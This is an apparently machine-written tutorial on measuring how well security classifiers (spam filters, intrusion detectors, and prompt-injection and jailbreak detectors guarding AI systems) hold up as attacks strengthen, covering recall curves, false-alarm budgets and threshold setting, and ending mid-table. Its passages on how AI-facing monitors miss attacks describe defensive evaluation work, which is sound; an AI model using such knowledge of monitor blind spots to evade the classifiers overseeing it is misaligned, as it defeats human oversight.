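# Measuring how well security classifiers detect attacks as the attacks get stronger

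## What a security classifier decides and how its errors are counted

A security classifier is a program that sorts incoming items into attacks and harmless items. Spam filters do this for email, malware scanners for files and intrusion detection systems for network traffic. Newer classifiers look for forged images and voices, or screen the requests people send to an AI system. In all of these cases, unlike in classifying plant species, the person behind a flagged item wants it to pass and can change it until it does.

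The standard way to test a classifier is to set aside some of the data collected during its design and count its mistakes on that data. This assumes that later data will resemble the earlier data. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, pointed out that the assumption fails once an adversary adapts to the classifier. They proposed that designers simulate attacks before deployment and measure how far performance falls. This requires a way to count errors and an explicit description of the attacker.

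### Scores, the threshold and the error table

Most detectors give each sample x (an email, a file, a network connection) a score s(x), with higher scores for more suspicious samples. The operator sets a threshold t, and the detector raises an alarm when s(x) is above t. The score may be the probability that the sample is an attack. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) studies detectors of prompt injection (text planted in material that an AI system reads, in order to redirect it) and counts a miss whenever that probability is below a fixed threshold for a real attack. Other scores have no natural unit, but the decisions depend only on the order of the scores and the position of the threshold.

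Once t is in place, every sample ends up in one of four cells. Suppose that a mail filter handles 10,000 messages, of which 200 are spam:

| | Spam (200) | Legitimate (9,800) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 180 caught attacks (true positives, TP) | 98 false alarms (false positives, FP) |
| No alarm | 20 missed attacks (false negatives, FN) | 9,702 correct passes (true negatives, TN) |

The usual measures are all ratios of these counts:

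- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 180 / 200 = 90%
- False positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN) = 98 / 9,800 = 1%
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 180 / 278 = 64.7%
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all samples = 9,882 / 10,000 = 98.8%
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 360 / 478 = 75.3%

Recall, which many papers call the detection rate or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign samples that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are attacks. Accuracy is the share of all samples that the detector classifies correctly, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

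Recall uses only the spam column and FPR only the legitimate column, so neither changes when spam becomes more or less common. *Confidently Wrong* calls this property base-rate invariance. The other three measures use both columns, so they do change. If half of the 10,000 messages were spam, the same filter at the same threshold would have a precision of 98.9%, about 33 percentage points higher, and a lower accuracy of 94.5%.

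### Moving the threshold: ROC and AUC

Lowering the threshold can add alarms but never remove them, so recall and FPR each rise or stay the same. For example, a spam filter might give four spam messages scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and five legitimate ones scores of 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. At a threshold of 0.75, the filter catches two of the four spam messages and raises no false alarms (recall 50%, FPR 0%). At 0.50, it catches three and flags one legitimate message (recall 75%, FPR 20%). At 0.25, it catches all four but flags two legitimate messages (recall 100%, FPR 40%). The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs for all thresholds, with FPR on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical.

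The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes the plot in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn attack has a higher score than a randomly drawn benign sample. The small example contains 20 pairs of one spam and one benign message, and the spam message has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUC is 0.85. Adding up the area under the plotted steps gives the same figure.

AUC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors across many settings. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026), which tests a monitor for tampering with a surgical robot, uses it for that purpose but warns that AUC "is not a deployment figure". A detector can have a high AUC and still catch no attacks at a low FPR if a few benign samples score very high. For example, if a detector scores 2% of benign samples above every attack and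 the other 98% below every attack, its AUC is 0.98. But an operator who tolerates an FPR of at most 1% must set the threshold among those high-scoring benign samples, and the detector then catches nothing. Measuring the area under only part of the curve partly fixes this. Biggio and colleagues did this for spam filters, using only false positive rates from 0 to 10%, but that area still averages over thresholds that an operator might never use.

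A detector that flagged samples at random would flag the same share of attacks as of benign samples, so its ROC curve would be the diagonal on which recall equals FPR. Products in actual use can fall close to that line. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), a Cisco scanner for the connections between AI agents and outside tools caught 15.9% of 731 malicious sessions at its default threshold, with an FPR of 16.3%. On those data, it did no better than random flagging. The comparison group consisted of sessions in which no attack took effect, which may put a scanner that looks for signs of tampering at a disadvantage, because flagging a failed attack would count as a false positive.

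### Describing the attacker

An error count under attack means little unless the evaluator specifies the attacker. Biggio and colleagues describe the attacker by her goal, knowledge and capability. They assume she acts rationally, so a full description of these three determines her best attack, which the evaluator must then simulate.

Attackers' goals differ first in the kind of security violation they involve. An integrity violation gets malicious samples past the classifier, an availability violation denies legitimate users the service, and a privacy violation extracts confidential information from the system. Goals also differ in specificity. A spammer may need one particular message to arrive, or may only need a large share of a million messages to get through.

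An attacker's knowledge can cover the training data, the classifier's features, learning algorithm and trained parameters, and any feedback available from submitting samples. A white-box attacker knows all of this. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, use "black-box" for an attacker with minimal knowledge, who may be able to query the system and see its answers, and "gray-box" for everything in between. Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns* that even a black-box attacker knows what task the classifier performs, and therefore roughly what data its designers trained it on.

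Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography is one guide to how much knowledge an evaluation should grant the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) uses this principle, under which a defender assumes that the adversary knows how the system works and keeps secret only something small and replaceable, such as a key. A detector that withstands white-box attackers will also withstand those who know less, but the reverse does not hold.

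An attacker's capability covers whether she can alter training data or only the samples that the finished classifier sees, how many samples she controls, and which features she can change and by how much. The application limits these changes. For example, an altered malicious program must still run and do its damage, and some features cannot change independently of others. Carlini and colleagues give a further reason to specify the attacker. Without that specification, a claim that a detector is robust is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker without limits can always win.

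### Evasion and its neighbours

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters malicious samples so that a trained classifier labels them benign. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that training produces a faulty classifier. An evaluator cannot tell the two apart from missed attacks alone, because poisoning can also aim to cause them. Older papers distinguish the attacks by when the attacker intervenes, calling those on a trained classifier "exploratory" and those on its training "causative".

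A different kind of attacker wants false alarms. She may want the filter to block legitimate mail, or to bury analysts under alerts until they stop reading them. Her success appears in the FPR, whereas the evader's appears in recall. *Silent Blindness* (2026), an analysis of what hardware faults do to malware detectors built into chips, uses exactly this distinction to sort its faults. A fault counts as evasion if it lowers recall by at least a set amount and as denial of service if it raises the FPR by at least a set amount. When a fault does both, the label is evasion, because malware still gets through. In the system that the paper assumes, a second check examines every flagged program, so a false alarm costs some work and a miss is a security failure. (The faults change the detector and leave the malware alone, so they are not evasion attacks in the ordinary sense; it is the sorting rule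 that carries over.)

The attacks considered here are evasion attacks, which move messages from the "caught" cell of the mail filter's table to the "missed" cell and leave the legitimate column unchanged. Biggio and colleagues assume this in their spam scenario, where the attacker can manipulate every spam message but no legitimate ones. The FPR therefore stays at 1% whatever the spammer does, as long as the operator doesn't change the threshold.

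### Attack strength, attack budget and adaptive attacks

When a filter flags a spammer's 100-word message, she may be able to lower its score by changing some of the words, but she cannot change them all because the message must stay readable and still sell her product. The number of words changed is the attack strength, which the evaluator varies. The attack budget is the maximum strength the evaluator allows at one point of the test, for example ten words. A spammer with a budget of ten may change only four if that is enough to get past the filter.

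Biggio and colleagues set this limit in their spam example. They record each word as present or absent and count the entries that differ between the original and altered messages (the Hamming distance). *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) applies the idea to malware and counts an evasion as successful only if the altered sample differs from the original in at most k features. The unit depends on the problem. In *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026), the attacker plants forged evidence in a document that an automated judge reads, and the limit is the fraction of the document, from 0 to 1, that the attacker may write.

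The budget limits how much the spammer can change, but not how well she chooses her changes. One spammer might reuse ten changes that worked against another filter, while a second picks ten for their effect on this filter's score. An attack designed or tuned against the detector under test is called adaptive, and it can do far more damage than a borrowed one at the same budget. Carlini and colleagues call evaluations against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". An adaptive attack doesn't have to be white-box, because a spammer who sees only whether her test messages arrive can still use those results to tune her changes.

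Papers count the attacker's successes in more than one way, and the differences are large enough to mislead. Suppose that with a budget of ten words the spammer gets 90 of the 180 caught messages past the filter, that the 20 missed messages stay missed, and that every altered message still serves its purpose. Recall is now 90 out of 200, or 45%, and the evasion rate, the share of working attacks that the filter does not flag, is 55%. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports an attack success rate instead, which counts only samples that the detector caught before the attack. Here that would be 90 out of 180, or 50%. The two are connected:

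recall under attack = clean recall × (1 − attack success rate)

where clean recall is the recall on unaltered attacks, 90% in the example. For a good detector the gap is small. A detector with a clean recall of 20% that loses half of its catches also has an attack success rate of 50%, but its evasion rate is 90%. The paper is aware of the difficulty and compares its detectors only on malware that all of them caught beforehand. That puts every detector on the same samples, though these are the samples easiest to detect, and clean recall then has to appear as a separate figure.

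### The recall curve

An evaluator produces a recall curve by measuring recall at increasing attack budgets while keeping the threshold fixed. The horizontal axis shows the attack budget and the vertical axis shows recall. The curve starts at a budget of zero, where recall is the clean recall. At each larger budget, the attacker alters the attack samples as best she can within the limit, and the evaluator counts how many the detector flags. The benign samples are needed only to fix the FPR. An ROC curve instead varies the threshold and keeps the samples the same. Biggio and Roli call the general form a security evaluation curve, in which the vertical axis may be accuracy or another measure of performance.

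The same curve can be computed another way. Each attack sample has a smallest budget at which some permitted change gets it past the detector, and this budget is zero if the detector misses the unchanged sample. Recall at budget b is the share of samples whose smallest budget is greater than b. If five spam messages need 0, 3, 5, 8 and 20 changed words, recall is 80% at a budget of zero, 60% at three, 40% at five, 20% at eight and 0% at twenty. Against the best possible attacker, recall never rises as the budget grows, because a spammer who may change eight words may also change only five.

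Evaluators rarely know these smallest budgets. Carlini and colleagues note that computing worst-case performance exactly is usually intractable, so evaluators approximate it by running attacks. An attack that succeeds with eight changes proves that eight are enough, but five might also have worked, so *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* labels each minimum budget it finds an upper bound. A measured recall curve therefore lies on or above the curve that the best possible attacker would produce on the same samples.

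## Why recall is plotted against attack strength

A recall curve shows one of the five measures from the mail filter's table and leaves out FPR, precision, accuracy and F1. The case for doing so rests on three premises:

- The attacker alters malicious samples and leaves benign ones alone.
- The detector does not change during the test.
- The operator keeps the threshold where it was before the attack.

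A benign sample's score depends only on the sample and the detector. If those and the threshold stay fixed, the detector makes the same decision on that sample at every attack budget. Caught and missed attacks always add up to the number of attack samples, so recall determines both counts. The recall at a given budget, the FPR, and the numbers of attack and benign samples are therefore enough to fill in the whole confusion matrix for that budget.

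The same reasoning applies outside spam. Biggio and colleagues simulated attacks on a system that checks people's identity by face and fingerprint. At one setting the system accepted 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors. Seen as a detector of impostors, it had a recall of 99.9% and an FPR of 10%. An impostor with a perfect copy of a user's face got in about 10% of the time, which put recall at 90%, and one with a perfect copy of the fingerprint got in about 70% of the time, which put it at 30%. The FPR stayed at 10% throughout, because the genuine users were doing nothing different. (The simulation gave each impostor the matching score of a real user. Biggio and colleagues concede that this may be too pessimistic, since real fakes are imperfect.)

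### A test on car networks

Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025) mainly report recall in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, and they justify this with the fixed-negatives argument. They tested intrusion detectors for the controller area network, over which a car's control units exchange short messages called packets. The attacker controls one unit and sends packets with false sensor readings or commands. They reason that false positives and true negatives cannot change because she doesn't touch the legitimate traffic.

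The study compared six detectors that learn what normal traffic looks like and flag packets that depart from it. Two are autoencoders, networks that compress their input and try to reconstruct it. The smaller one reads one packet at a time, and the larger one, CANdito, reads windows of 40. The other four are recurrent networks (two LSTMs and two GRUs) that forecast the next packet from the previous 39. The attacks came from two datasets of real driving, one with five kinds of synthetic attack added and one with two kinds of attack carried out on a moving car.

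Three algorithms then altered the malicious packets to lower their scores. In the white-box case, the algorithms worked directly on the detector under test. In the grey-box case the attacker had only the detector's training data, and in the black-box case only similar data, so in both cases the attacker had to build a substitute detector and hope that packets that fooled it would also fool the target. The table gives recall in percent. The first column is the unweighted average of the study's seven figures for unaltered attacks, one for each kind of attack. Recall for altered packets is averaged over the kinds of attack and the algorithms.

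| Detector | Unaltered | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-packet autoencoder | 55 | 35 | 52 | 51 |
| CANdito | 76 | 71 | 72 | 73 |
| Short LSTM | 71 | 47 | 64 | 64 |
| Long LSTM | 69 | 45 | 62 | 62 |
| Short GRU | 71 | 49 | 64 | 64 |
| Long GRU | 71 | 48 | 64 | 64 |

On average, the four forecasting detectors lost 22 to 24 percentage points to a white-box attacker and about 7 to the other attackers. CANdito lost 5 at most. These averages make the detectors look better than they are, because they include weak algorithms that an attacker with a choice would not use. On attacks that write random values into packets, the most damaging algorithm cut the short LSTM's recall from 89% to 29%, while the least damaging one cut it by less than 3 points.

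Longari and colleagues found multiple cases where the altered signal ended up very close to what the car would have sent anyway. Such a packet gets past the detector but no longer does any harm, so recall on working attacks may be higher than the reported figures. For one kind of attack, the long GRU's recall rose from 51% to 68% after alterations whose average size rounds to zero. They suggest that alterations made without full knowledge can make an attack more conspicuous. That is plausible for large changes, but changes this small are unlikely to have caused the rise, and the two figures may not be comparable.

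An operator cannot decide from recall alone whether a detector is usable. In the same study, the short LSTM had a precision of only 45% on unaltered random-value attacks, so more than half of its alarms were false. Longari and colleagues treat this as not particularly relevant to their experiments, because the alterations do not affect benign packets. That is a good reason not to repeat the false-positive figure for every attack, but an operator still needs to see it once.

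### What happens when attacks are rare

In most security settings, attacks are a tiny share of the traffic, so measures that mix attacks with benign samples change very little when attacks evade detection. Suppose a network monitor sees 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its FPR is 1%. It raises 9,999 false alarms a day. With a recall of 90%, it also catches 90 attacks, for a total of 10,089 alarms. If attackers learn to evade it and recall falls to 30%, the total only falls to 10,029.

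The monitor now misses 70 attacks a day instead of 10, yet the number of alarms has fallen by only 0.6%. If benign events trigger false alarms independently, the daily count of false alarms has a standard deviation of about 100, so nobody watching the total would notice a drop of 60. Accuracy falls by 0.006 percentage points, from 98.9991% to 98.9931%. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have a higher accuracy, 99.99%.

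The next table compares this case with a test set in which half of the 1,000,000 events are attacks. The detector and the evasion are the same.

| Measure | 100 attacks: before | 100 attacks: after | 500,000 attacks: before | 500,000 attacks: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 30% | 90% | 30% |
| FPR | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | 0.89% | 0.30% | 98.9% | 96.8% |
| F1 | 1.77% | 0.59% | 94.2% | 45.8% |
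| Accuracy | 98.9991% | 98.9931% | 94.5% | 64.5% |

The evasion lowers accuracy noticeably only when attacks are common. Precision falls to about a third of its original value when attacks are rare, but by only two points on the balanced test set, where a reader who saw only precision might conclude that the evasion had failed. Recall falls by the same amount in both cases.

The precision figures for rare attacks also illustrate the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of judging how likely an alarm is to be real from the detector's error rates while ignoring how rare attacks are. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of benign events sounds as if its alarms should usually be right. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is real is

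precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the base rate, R the recall and F the FPR. With π = 0.0001, R = 0.9 and F = 0.01, this comes to 0.89%, or one real attack in 112 alarms. Stefan Axelsson made the point for intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

Raising recall barely improves precision, since even a detector that caught all 100 attacks would have a precision of only 0.99%. For half of the alarms to be real at a recall of 90%, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.009%, or 90 false alarms a day. Unless the FPR is acceptable, the detector's alarms are unusable and recall under attack isn't worth measuring.

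### Why one attack strength is not enough

The car study shows why recall needs to be measured at several attack strengths, not just under one attack. Longari and colleagues measured the size of each alteration as the largest change to any one field of a packet, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged this over the malicious packets. On random-value attacks against the short LSTM, one white-box algorithm made changes of 0.10 on average and left recall at 66%. Another made changes of 0.79 and left it at 29%. The second algorithm may have chosen its changes better, or it may simply have made bigger ones. When the attack instead made one signal drift gradually towards a false value, the algorithm with the smaller changes left recall lower (17% with changes of 0.13, against 24% with changes of 0.25). Longari and colleagues did not test the algorithms at a series of fixed limits on the size of changes,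 so their figures cannot separate the effect of better choices from that of bigger changes.

For their spam experiment, Biggio and colleagues took 20,000 emails from a public collection in order of arrival, trained filters on the first 10,000 and tested them on the rest. They built eight filters by pairing each of two standard learning methods (a support vector machine and logistic regression) with vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words. The simulated spammer knew each filter completely and could add or disguise words up to a limit per message, which the experimenters raised step by step. All eight filters compute a weighted sum over the words in a message, so the best alteration at each limit can be calculated exactly. The resulting curves therefore show how each filter performs against the best possible attacker under these rules, which is rarely true of curves for more complicated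 detectors.

Without an attack, the eight filters performed almost identically, so a designer could have picked any of them. Under attack, their performance fell at very different rates. Logistic regression with 20,000 words did clearly better than all the others at every attack budget, but every filter's performance reached zero between 30 and 50 changed words.

The vertical axis here was the partial AUC for false positive rates up to 10%. A value of zero means that every altered spam message scored below the top tenth of legitimate messages. An operator willing to block one legitimate email in ten would still have caught none of this spam, which is worse than flagging messages at random.

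The eight filters would have looked equally good in a test at zero changed words and equally useless in a test at 50. The differences that matter for choosing a filter appear only in between, and nobody could have known beforehand which attack strengths would show them. Curves can also cross. If one filter's recall falls from 95% to 20% over ten changed words and another's falls from 88% to 70%, the first looks better in a test without attacks and the second looks better in a test at ten words.

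In the experiment, the spammer changed entries in a list of which words each email contained. Nobody rewrote the actual emails, so some of the altered messages might have made poor advertisements. This affects the figure of 30 to 50 words more than the finding that filters that perform equally on unaltered email can differ greatly under attack.

*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) kept attack strength on the horizontal axis but replaced partial AUC with recall at an FPR of 1%, a form that later became common. It compared an ordinary linear classifier with three designed to resist evasion, on handwritten digits, spam and malicious PDF files. On the digits, all four caught almost 100% of the unaltered "attacks" and began to differ only as the alterations grew. The benign samples never change, so the threshold that gives an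 FPR of 1% is the same at every strength, and each curve describes one detector at one threshold.

Rota Bulò and colleagues also used the area under this curve to tune their classifiers, choosing the settings with the best average recall over all strengths. However, this average depends on where the evaluator ends the horizontal axis. Extending the axis into a range where every detector fails gives less weight to the range where the detectors differ.

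### Precision, cost and confident misses

The most practical objection to recall is that it doesn't measure what fraction of alarms are real attacks. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) examined 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. One of the ten is choosing performance measures that do not suit the application. As an example, they use an artificial dataset with one attack for every 100 benign samples, where a detector's ROC curve looks excellent but its precision is low. On such data, a recall of 90% at an FPR of 1% would give a precision of about 47%, and precision falls much further as attacks become rarer. They warn that even reporting both true and false positives can hide low precision.

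They are right that precision belongs in an evaluation. Unlike recall, though, precision depends on the number of attacks, which the attacker controls, and this is a weakness in the vertical axis of an attack curve. Suppose the attackers who cut the network monitor's recall to 30% also send ten times as many attacks. The monitor now catches 300 of 1,000 attacks and still raises 9,999 false alarms. Precision rises from 0.89% before the evasion to 2.9%, and F1 rises from 1.8% to 5.3%, even though the number of missed attacks rises from 10 to 700. A sensible compromise is to plot recall and separately state the precision at one or more realistic base rates, which the formula above gives for any point on the curve.

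Another approach puts a price on each kind of error. The expected cost per event is

cost = π(1 − R) × cost of a miss + (1 − π)F × cost of a false alarm

If a false alarm costs the network monitor's operator $10 of an analyst's time and a miss costs $1,000, the evasion raises the daily cost from $109,990 to $169,990, or by 55%. If a miss costs $100,000, the increase is 545%. Managers can use these figures, and comparing costs is the right way to choose between thresholds, where fewer misses mean more false alarms. For a single detector at a fixed threshold, however, the cost of false alarms is constant and the cost of misses is a straight-line function of recall. The cost curve is then the recall curve turned upside down and rescaled, and the scale depends on prices and a base rate that are often guesses. Cárdenas and Baras (2006) proposed plotting recall against the share of alarms that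 are false, with separate curves for different base rates, to avoid committing to one guess.

*Confidently Wrong* makes a different objection, that recall counts all misses equally. A prompt injection detector can miss an attack by scoring it just below the threshold or by scoring it near zero. The second kind of miss is worse if the AI system behind the detector treats a low score as evidence that the text is safe. The paper proposes a severity measure S, the average of 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is the detector's estimated probability of attack. An S close to 1 means that the detector rated the missed attacks as almost certainly harmless.

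The paper set a threshold for each of three detectors on simple direct prompts, aiming for an FPR of 1%, and kept it fixed while the kind of attack changed. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, while S stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and kind of attack. Few of the misses were borderline, so sending borderline cases to a human reviewer would catch few of them. S was nearly the same whether a detector missed almost no attacks or almost all of them, which is a reason to keep recall as the main measure.

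Reports of S should also give the threshold t. Every missed attack has a p below t, so S is always greater than 1 − t. A detector with a threshold of 0.02, for example, always has an S above 0.98, even if every attack it misses scores just below the threshold.

*Confidently Wrong* makes a stronger case against the usual calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities differ from actual frequencies over attacks and benign samples together. It proves that m confident misses among N samples can add at most m/N to this error, so the monitor's 70 misses in 1,000,000 events would add at most 0.00007. One detector had a calibration error of 0.062 overall, which would pass a standard audit, but 0.907 on the attacks alone. Accuracy also fails to reflect evasion, because the misses are such a small share of all samples.

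### When the premises fail

Some attackers, such as those who try to cause false alarms, do change how benign samples are classified. Other attacks can do so as a side effect. Five of the six detectors in the car study read windows that can contain both malicious and legitimate packets, so an altered packet may change the score of a legitimate one in the same window. The claim that false positives stay fixed is therefore exactly true only for the sixth detector, which reads one packet at a time. Evaluators should recount false positives at each budget for detectors that read mixed windows.

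The argument fails more completely when the detector is retrained. Biggio and colleagues tested an intrusion detector that learns normal behaviour from the traffic it sees, so an attacker can add her own samples to the training data. They tried two settings of the learning method. One was slightly better without an attack but did worse than the other once attack samples made up about 1% of the training data. The other hardly changed until attack samples exceeded 30%. Each point on these curves describes a different detector, which gives new scores to benign packets as well as malicious ones, so recall at the old threshold would come with an unknown FPR. They again used partial AUC, which takes the new benign scores into account.

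Defenders cause the same problem when they retrain a detector on altered attacks to make it more robust. Longari and colleagues warn that this can raise the number of false alarms. Rota Bulò and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a classifier that fits tightly around legitimate samples is harder to evade but flags more of them. A retrained detector may therefore look better at its old threshold partly because it flags more samples of every kind, legitimate ones included. To compare it fairly with the original, the evaluator has to set a new threshold that gives the same FPR.

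The threshold can also change while the detector stays the same. An operator who notices missed attacks may lower it until recall is back at 90%, so the recall curve looks flat while false alarms increase. Some teams have no fixed threshold and instead review a set number of the highest-scoring events each day. When attacks drop out of that list, benign events replace them, so the FPR rises a little as recall falls.

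Even when all three premises hold, recall is only informative alongside the FPR. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 100% at every attack budget. One that flags a random half of all samples has a recall of about 50% at every budget, and no attacker can lower it. Both curves are flat, but neither detector can distinguish attacks from normal data. In practice, researchers testing detectors for power grids found some that flagged nearly all normal data.

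A detector can also look robust because its recall is already zero and cannot fall. The one-packet autoencoder in the car study caught none of the attacks that inserted copies of earlier valid packets, since each copy looks normal on its own. Its recall therefore changed by 0.0 percentage points under the alterations computed against it. Anyone who saw only that change, and not the clean recall of zero, could mistake it for the most robust detector in the study.

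## Setting the false-alarm budget and freezing the threshold

The evaluator settles the FPR before running any attacks. The work goes in this order:

1. Find out how many false alarms the operator can handle in a day.
2. Divide that number by the number of benign samples the detector judges in a day. The result is the false-alarm budget, the highest FPR the operator will accept.
3. Score benign samples like those the detector will meet in use, and find the threshold that keeps the FPR within the budget.
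4. Freeze the threshold and everything else that affects a sample's score.
5. Run the attacks and measure recall at that threshold for every attack budget.

An evaluator who sees attack results before choosing the FPR can, even unintentionally, pick the one that makes a favoured detector look best.

### Converting alarms per day into an FPR

Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, converted false-positive rates (FPRs) into daily false alarms for industrial plants. He compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and a real sodium test loop, using attacks of graded severity. Both processes supplied one set of readings every 30 seconds. A detector that judges every set makes 2 × 60 × 24 = 2,880 decisions a day, so an FPR of 0.1% produces about 3 false alarms a day and an FPR of 1% about 29. Blakely used 0.1% as his main budget and also reported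 results at 1% where the difference mattered. He fixed the budget before seeing any results, but left each control room to decide how many alarms it can tolerate.

The conversion matters because the same FPR can mean very different workloads. The table gives false alarms per day, assuming that nearly all samples are benign. The last row is the network monitor from the earlier example.

| Decisions per day | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.01% |
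|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| 2,880 | 29 | 2.9 | 0.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

To raise only 3 false alarms a day, the network monitor would need an FPR of 0.0003%. An evaluator who copied the plant study's FPR of 0.1% would test the monitor at a setting that produces 1,000 false alarms a day.

The row with 144 decisions also comes from Blakely's study. Some of his detectors score a whole window of readings at once, and one of them, an LSTM forecaster, produced about a twentieth as many scores as a detector that judges each reading. At an FPR of 0.1%, the forecaster would raise a false alarm about once a week. Blakely therefore calls the budget a ceiling on the alarm rate, not a count of alarms. False alarms may also come in runs, and an operator would probably treat three flagged readings in a row as one interruption. Giving detectors the same number of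 false alarms per day is fairer than giving them the same FPR when they decide at different intervals.

When a classifier screens requests to an AI system, a false alarm usually means that a user gets no answer, and it may take no analyst time. The budget is then the share of legitimate requests that the operator is willing to refuse.

### Reading recall at a threshold that exists

Suppose the evaluator has 10,000 benign samples and a budget of 0.1%, which allows ten false alarms. The evaluator sorts the samples' scores and sets the threshold at the eleventh-highest. If all the scores differ, exactly ten benign samples score above it.

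Many detectors give the same score to many samples, and then no threshold may produce exactly ten false alarms. Suppose that a detector gives whole-number scores from 0 to 9, that four benign samples score 9 and that twelve score 8. The evaluator has two options near the budget:

| Threshold | False alarms | FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (flags only 9s) | 4 | 0.04% | 30% |
| 7 (flags 8s and 9s) | 16 | 0.16% | 70% |

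Plotting software usually joins these two points of the ROC curve with a straight line, and at an FPR of 0.1% the line gives a recall of 50%. No threshold produces that result. Blakely's rule is to treat the ROC curve as a staircase and read recall at the last corner inside the budget, which here gives 30%. (An operator could reach 50% by flagging a random half of the samples that score 8, but few would want an alarm that depends on a coin toss.)

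The difference is largest at low FPRs, where a few benign samples separate one corner from the next. One of Blakely's detectors produced only about 11 distinct scores for some 11,500 benign samples. He left it out of the comparisons at fixed FPRs because it had essentially one usable threshold in that range.

The evaluator should set the threshold on benign samples that were not used to train the detector. Blakely concedes that he set his thresholds on training samples and did not measure the resulting bias. Models usually fit their training data more closely than new data, so the FPR in use would probably be higher than his estimates. Ideally, the evaluator keeps three separate sets of benign samples: one for training, one for setting the threshold and one for checking the resulting FPR.

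### Why AUC misleads at low false positive rates

The detector in the earlier example had an AUC of 0.98 but caught nothing at an FPR of 1%. This is possible because low FPRs cover such a narrow range that they barely affect the AUC. The part of the ROC curve below an FPR of 0.1% is only 0.001 wide, so it can add at most 0.001 to the AUC. The part above an FPR of 50%, where no operator would run a detector, always contributes at least half of the AUC, because recall never falls as the FPR rises.

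*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument about a different kind of classifier, a privacy attack that guesses whether a particular example was in a model's training data. A false positive here is a wrong claim that an example was in the data. The paper compares two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for any person. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first seriously violates anyone's privacy.

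They found a similar problem in a real attack, which guesses that an example was in the training data if the model's error on it is small. It was right 60% of the time on a balanced test set. But among the 1% of examples it rated most likely to be training data, it was right only 48% of the time, and at an FPR of 0.1% its recall was zero. Its AUC was still higher than that of the imagined attack that identifies a few people with certainty.

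Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting recall at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, together with the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes. On a linear axis, an FPR of 0.1% lies a thousandth of the way across the plot, too close to the edge to read. The same reasoning applies to security classifiers, because their operators also act on the samples with the highest scores.

Two invented detectors show how much the measures can disagree. Each ROC curve starts at the origin and joins the points in the table with straight lines.

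| | Recall at FPR 0.1% | Recall at FPR 1% | Recall at FPR 10% | Recall at FPR 100% | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 10% | 60% | 98% | 100% | 0.965 |
| Detector B | 70% | 75% | 80% | 100% | 0.887 |

Detector A has the higher AUC, but at an FPR of 0.1% it catches a seventh as many attacks as detector B. Their ROC curves cross at an FPR of about 5%. At a plant where the detector makes 2,880 decisions a day, A is the better choice only if the operator accepts nearly 150 false alarms a day.

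AUC and the detection rate at a low FPR can also rank real detectors in opposite orders. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make an AI model give answers it would normally refuse. One detector, MTK, compares the model's internal activity on a new prompt with its activity on known benign and malicious prompts. A much simpler filter flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability. On Llama-2, MTK had an average AUC of 0.935 over twelve families of jailbreaks, and the filter had 0.574. But with thresholds set for an FPR of 1%, MTK caught an average of 12.5% of the jailbreaks and the filter caught 17.1%. The filter also raised fewer false alarms, with a measured FPR of 0.6% against 1.4% for MTK.

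Much of that average comes from one attack family with very unusual text, where the filter caught every attack. The filter missed most fluent attacks, so it would be a poor defence on its own. But an evaluator who chose by AUC would have rejected it and kept a detector that caught none of that family at the same false-alarm budget.

### How Anthropic set the thresholds of its Constitutional Classifiers

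*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the AI company Anthropic that uses two classifiers to monitor a language model. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. The paper gives the most detail about thresholds for the version designed to block help with chemical weapons.

A single classifier needs no attack data to set its threshold, because the best choice is simply the lowest threshold that keeps the FPR within the budget. With two classifiers, many pairs of thresholds meet the same FPR limit, and some catch more attacks than others. Sharma and colleagues tried different pairs and chose the one with the highest recall on a set of jailbreak attempts, subject to limits on three sets of benign data:

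| Benign data | Limit for the whole system |
|---|---|
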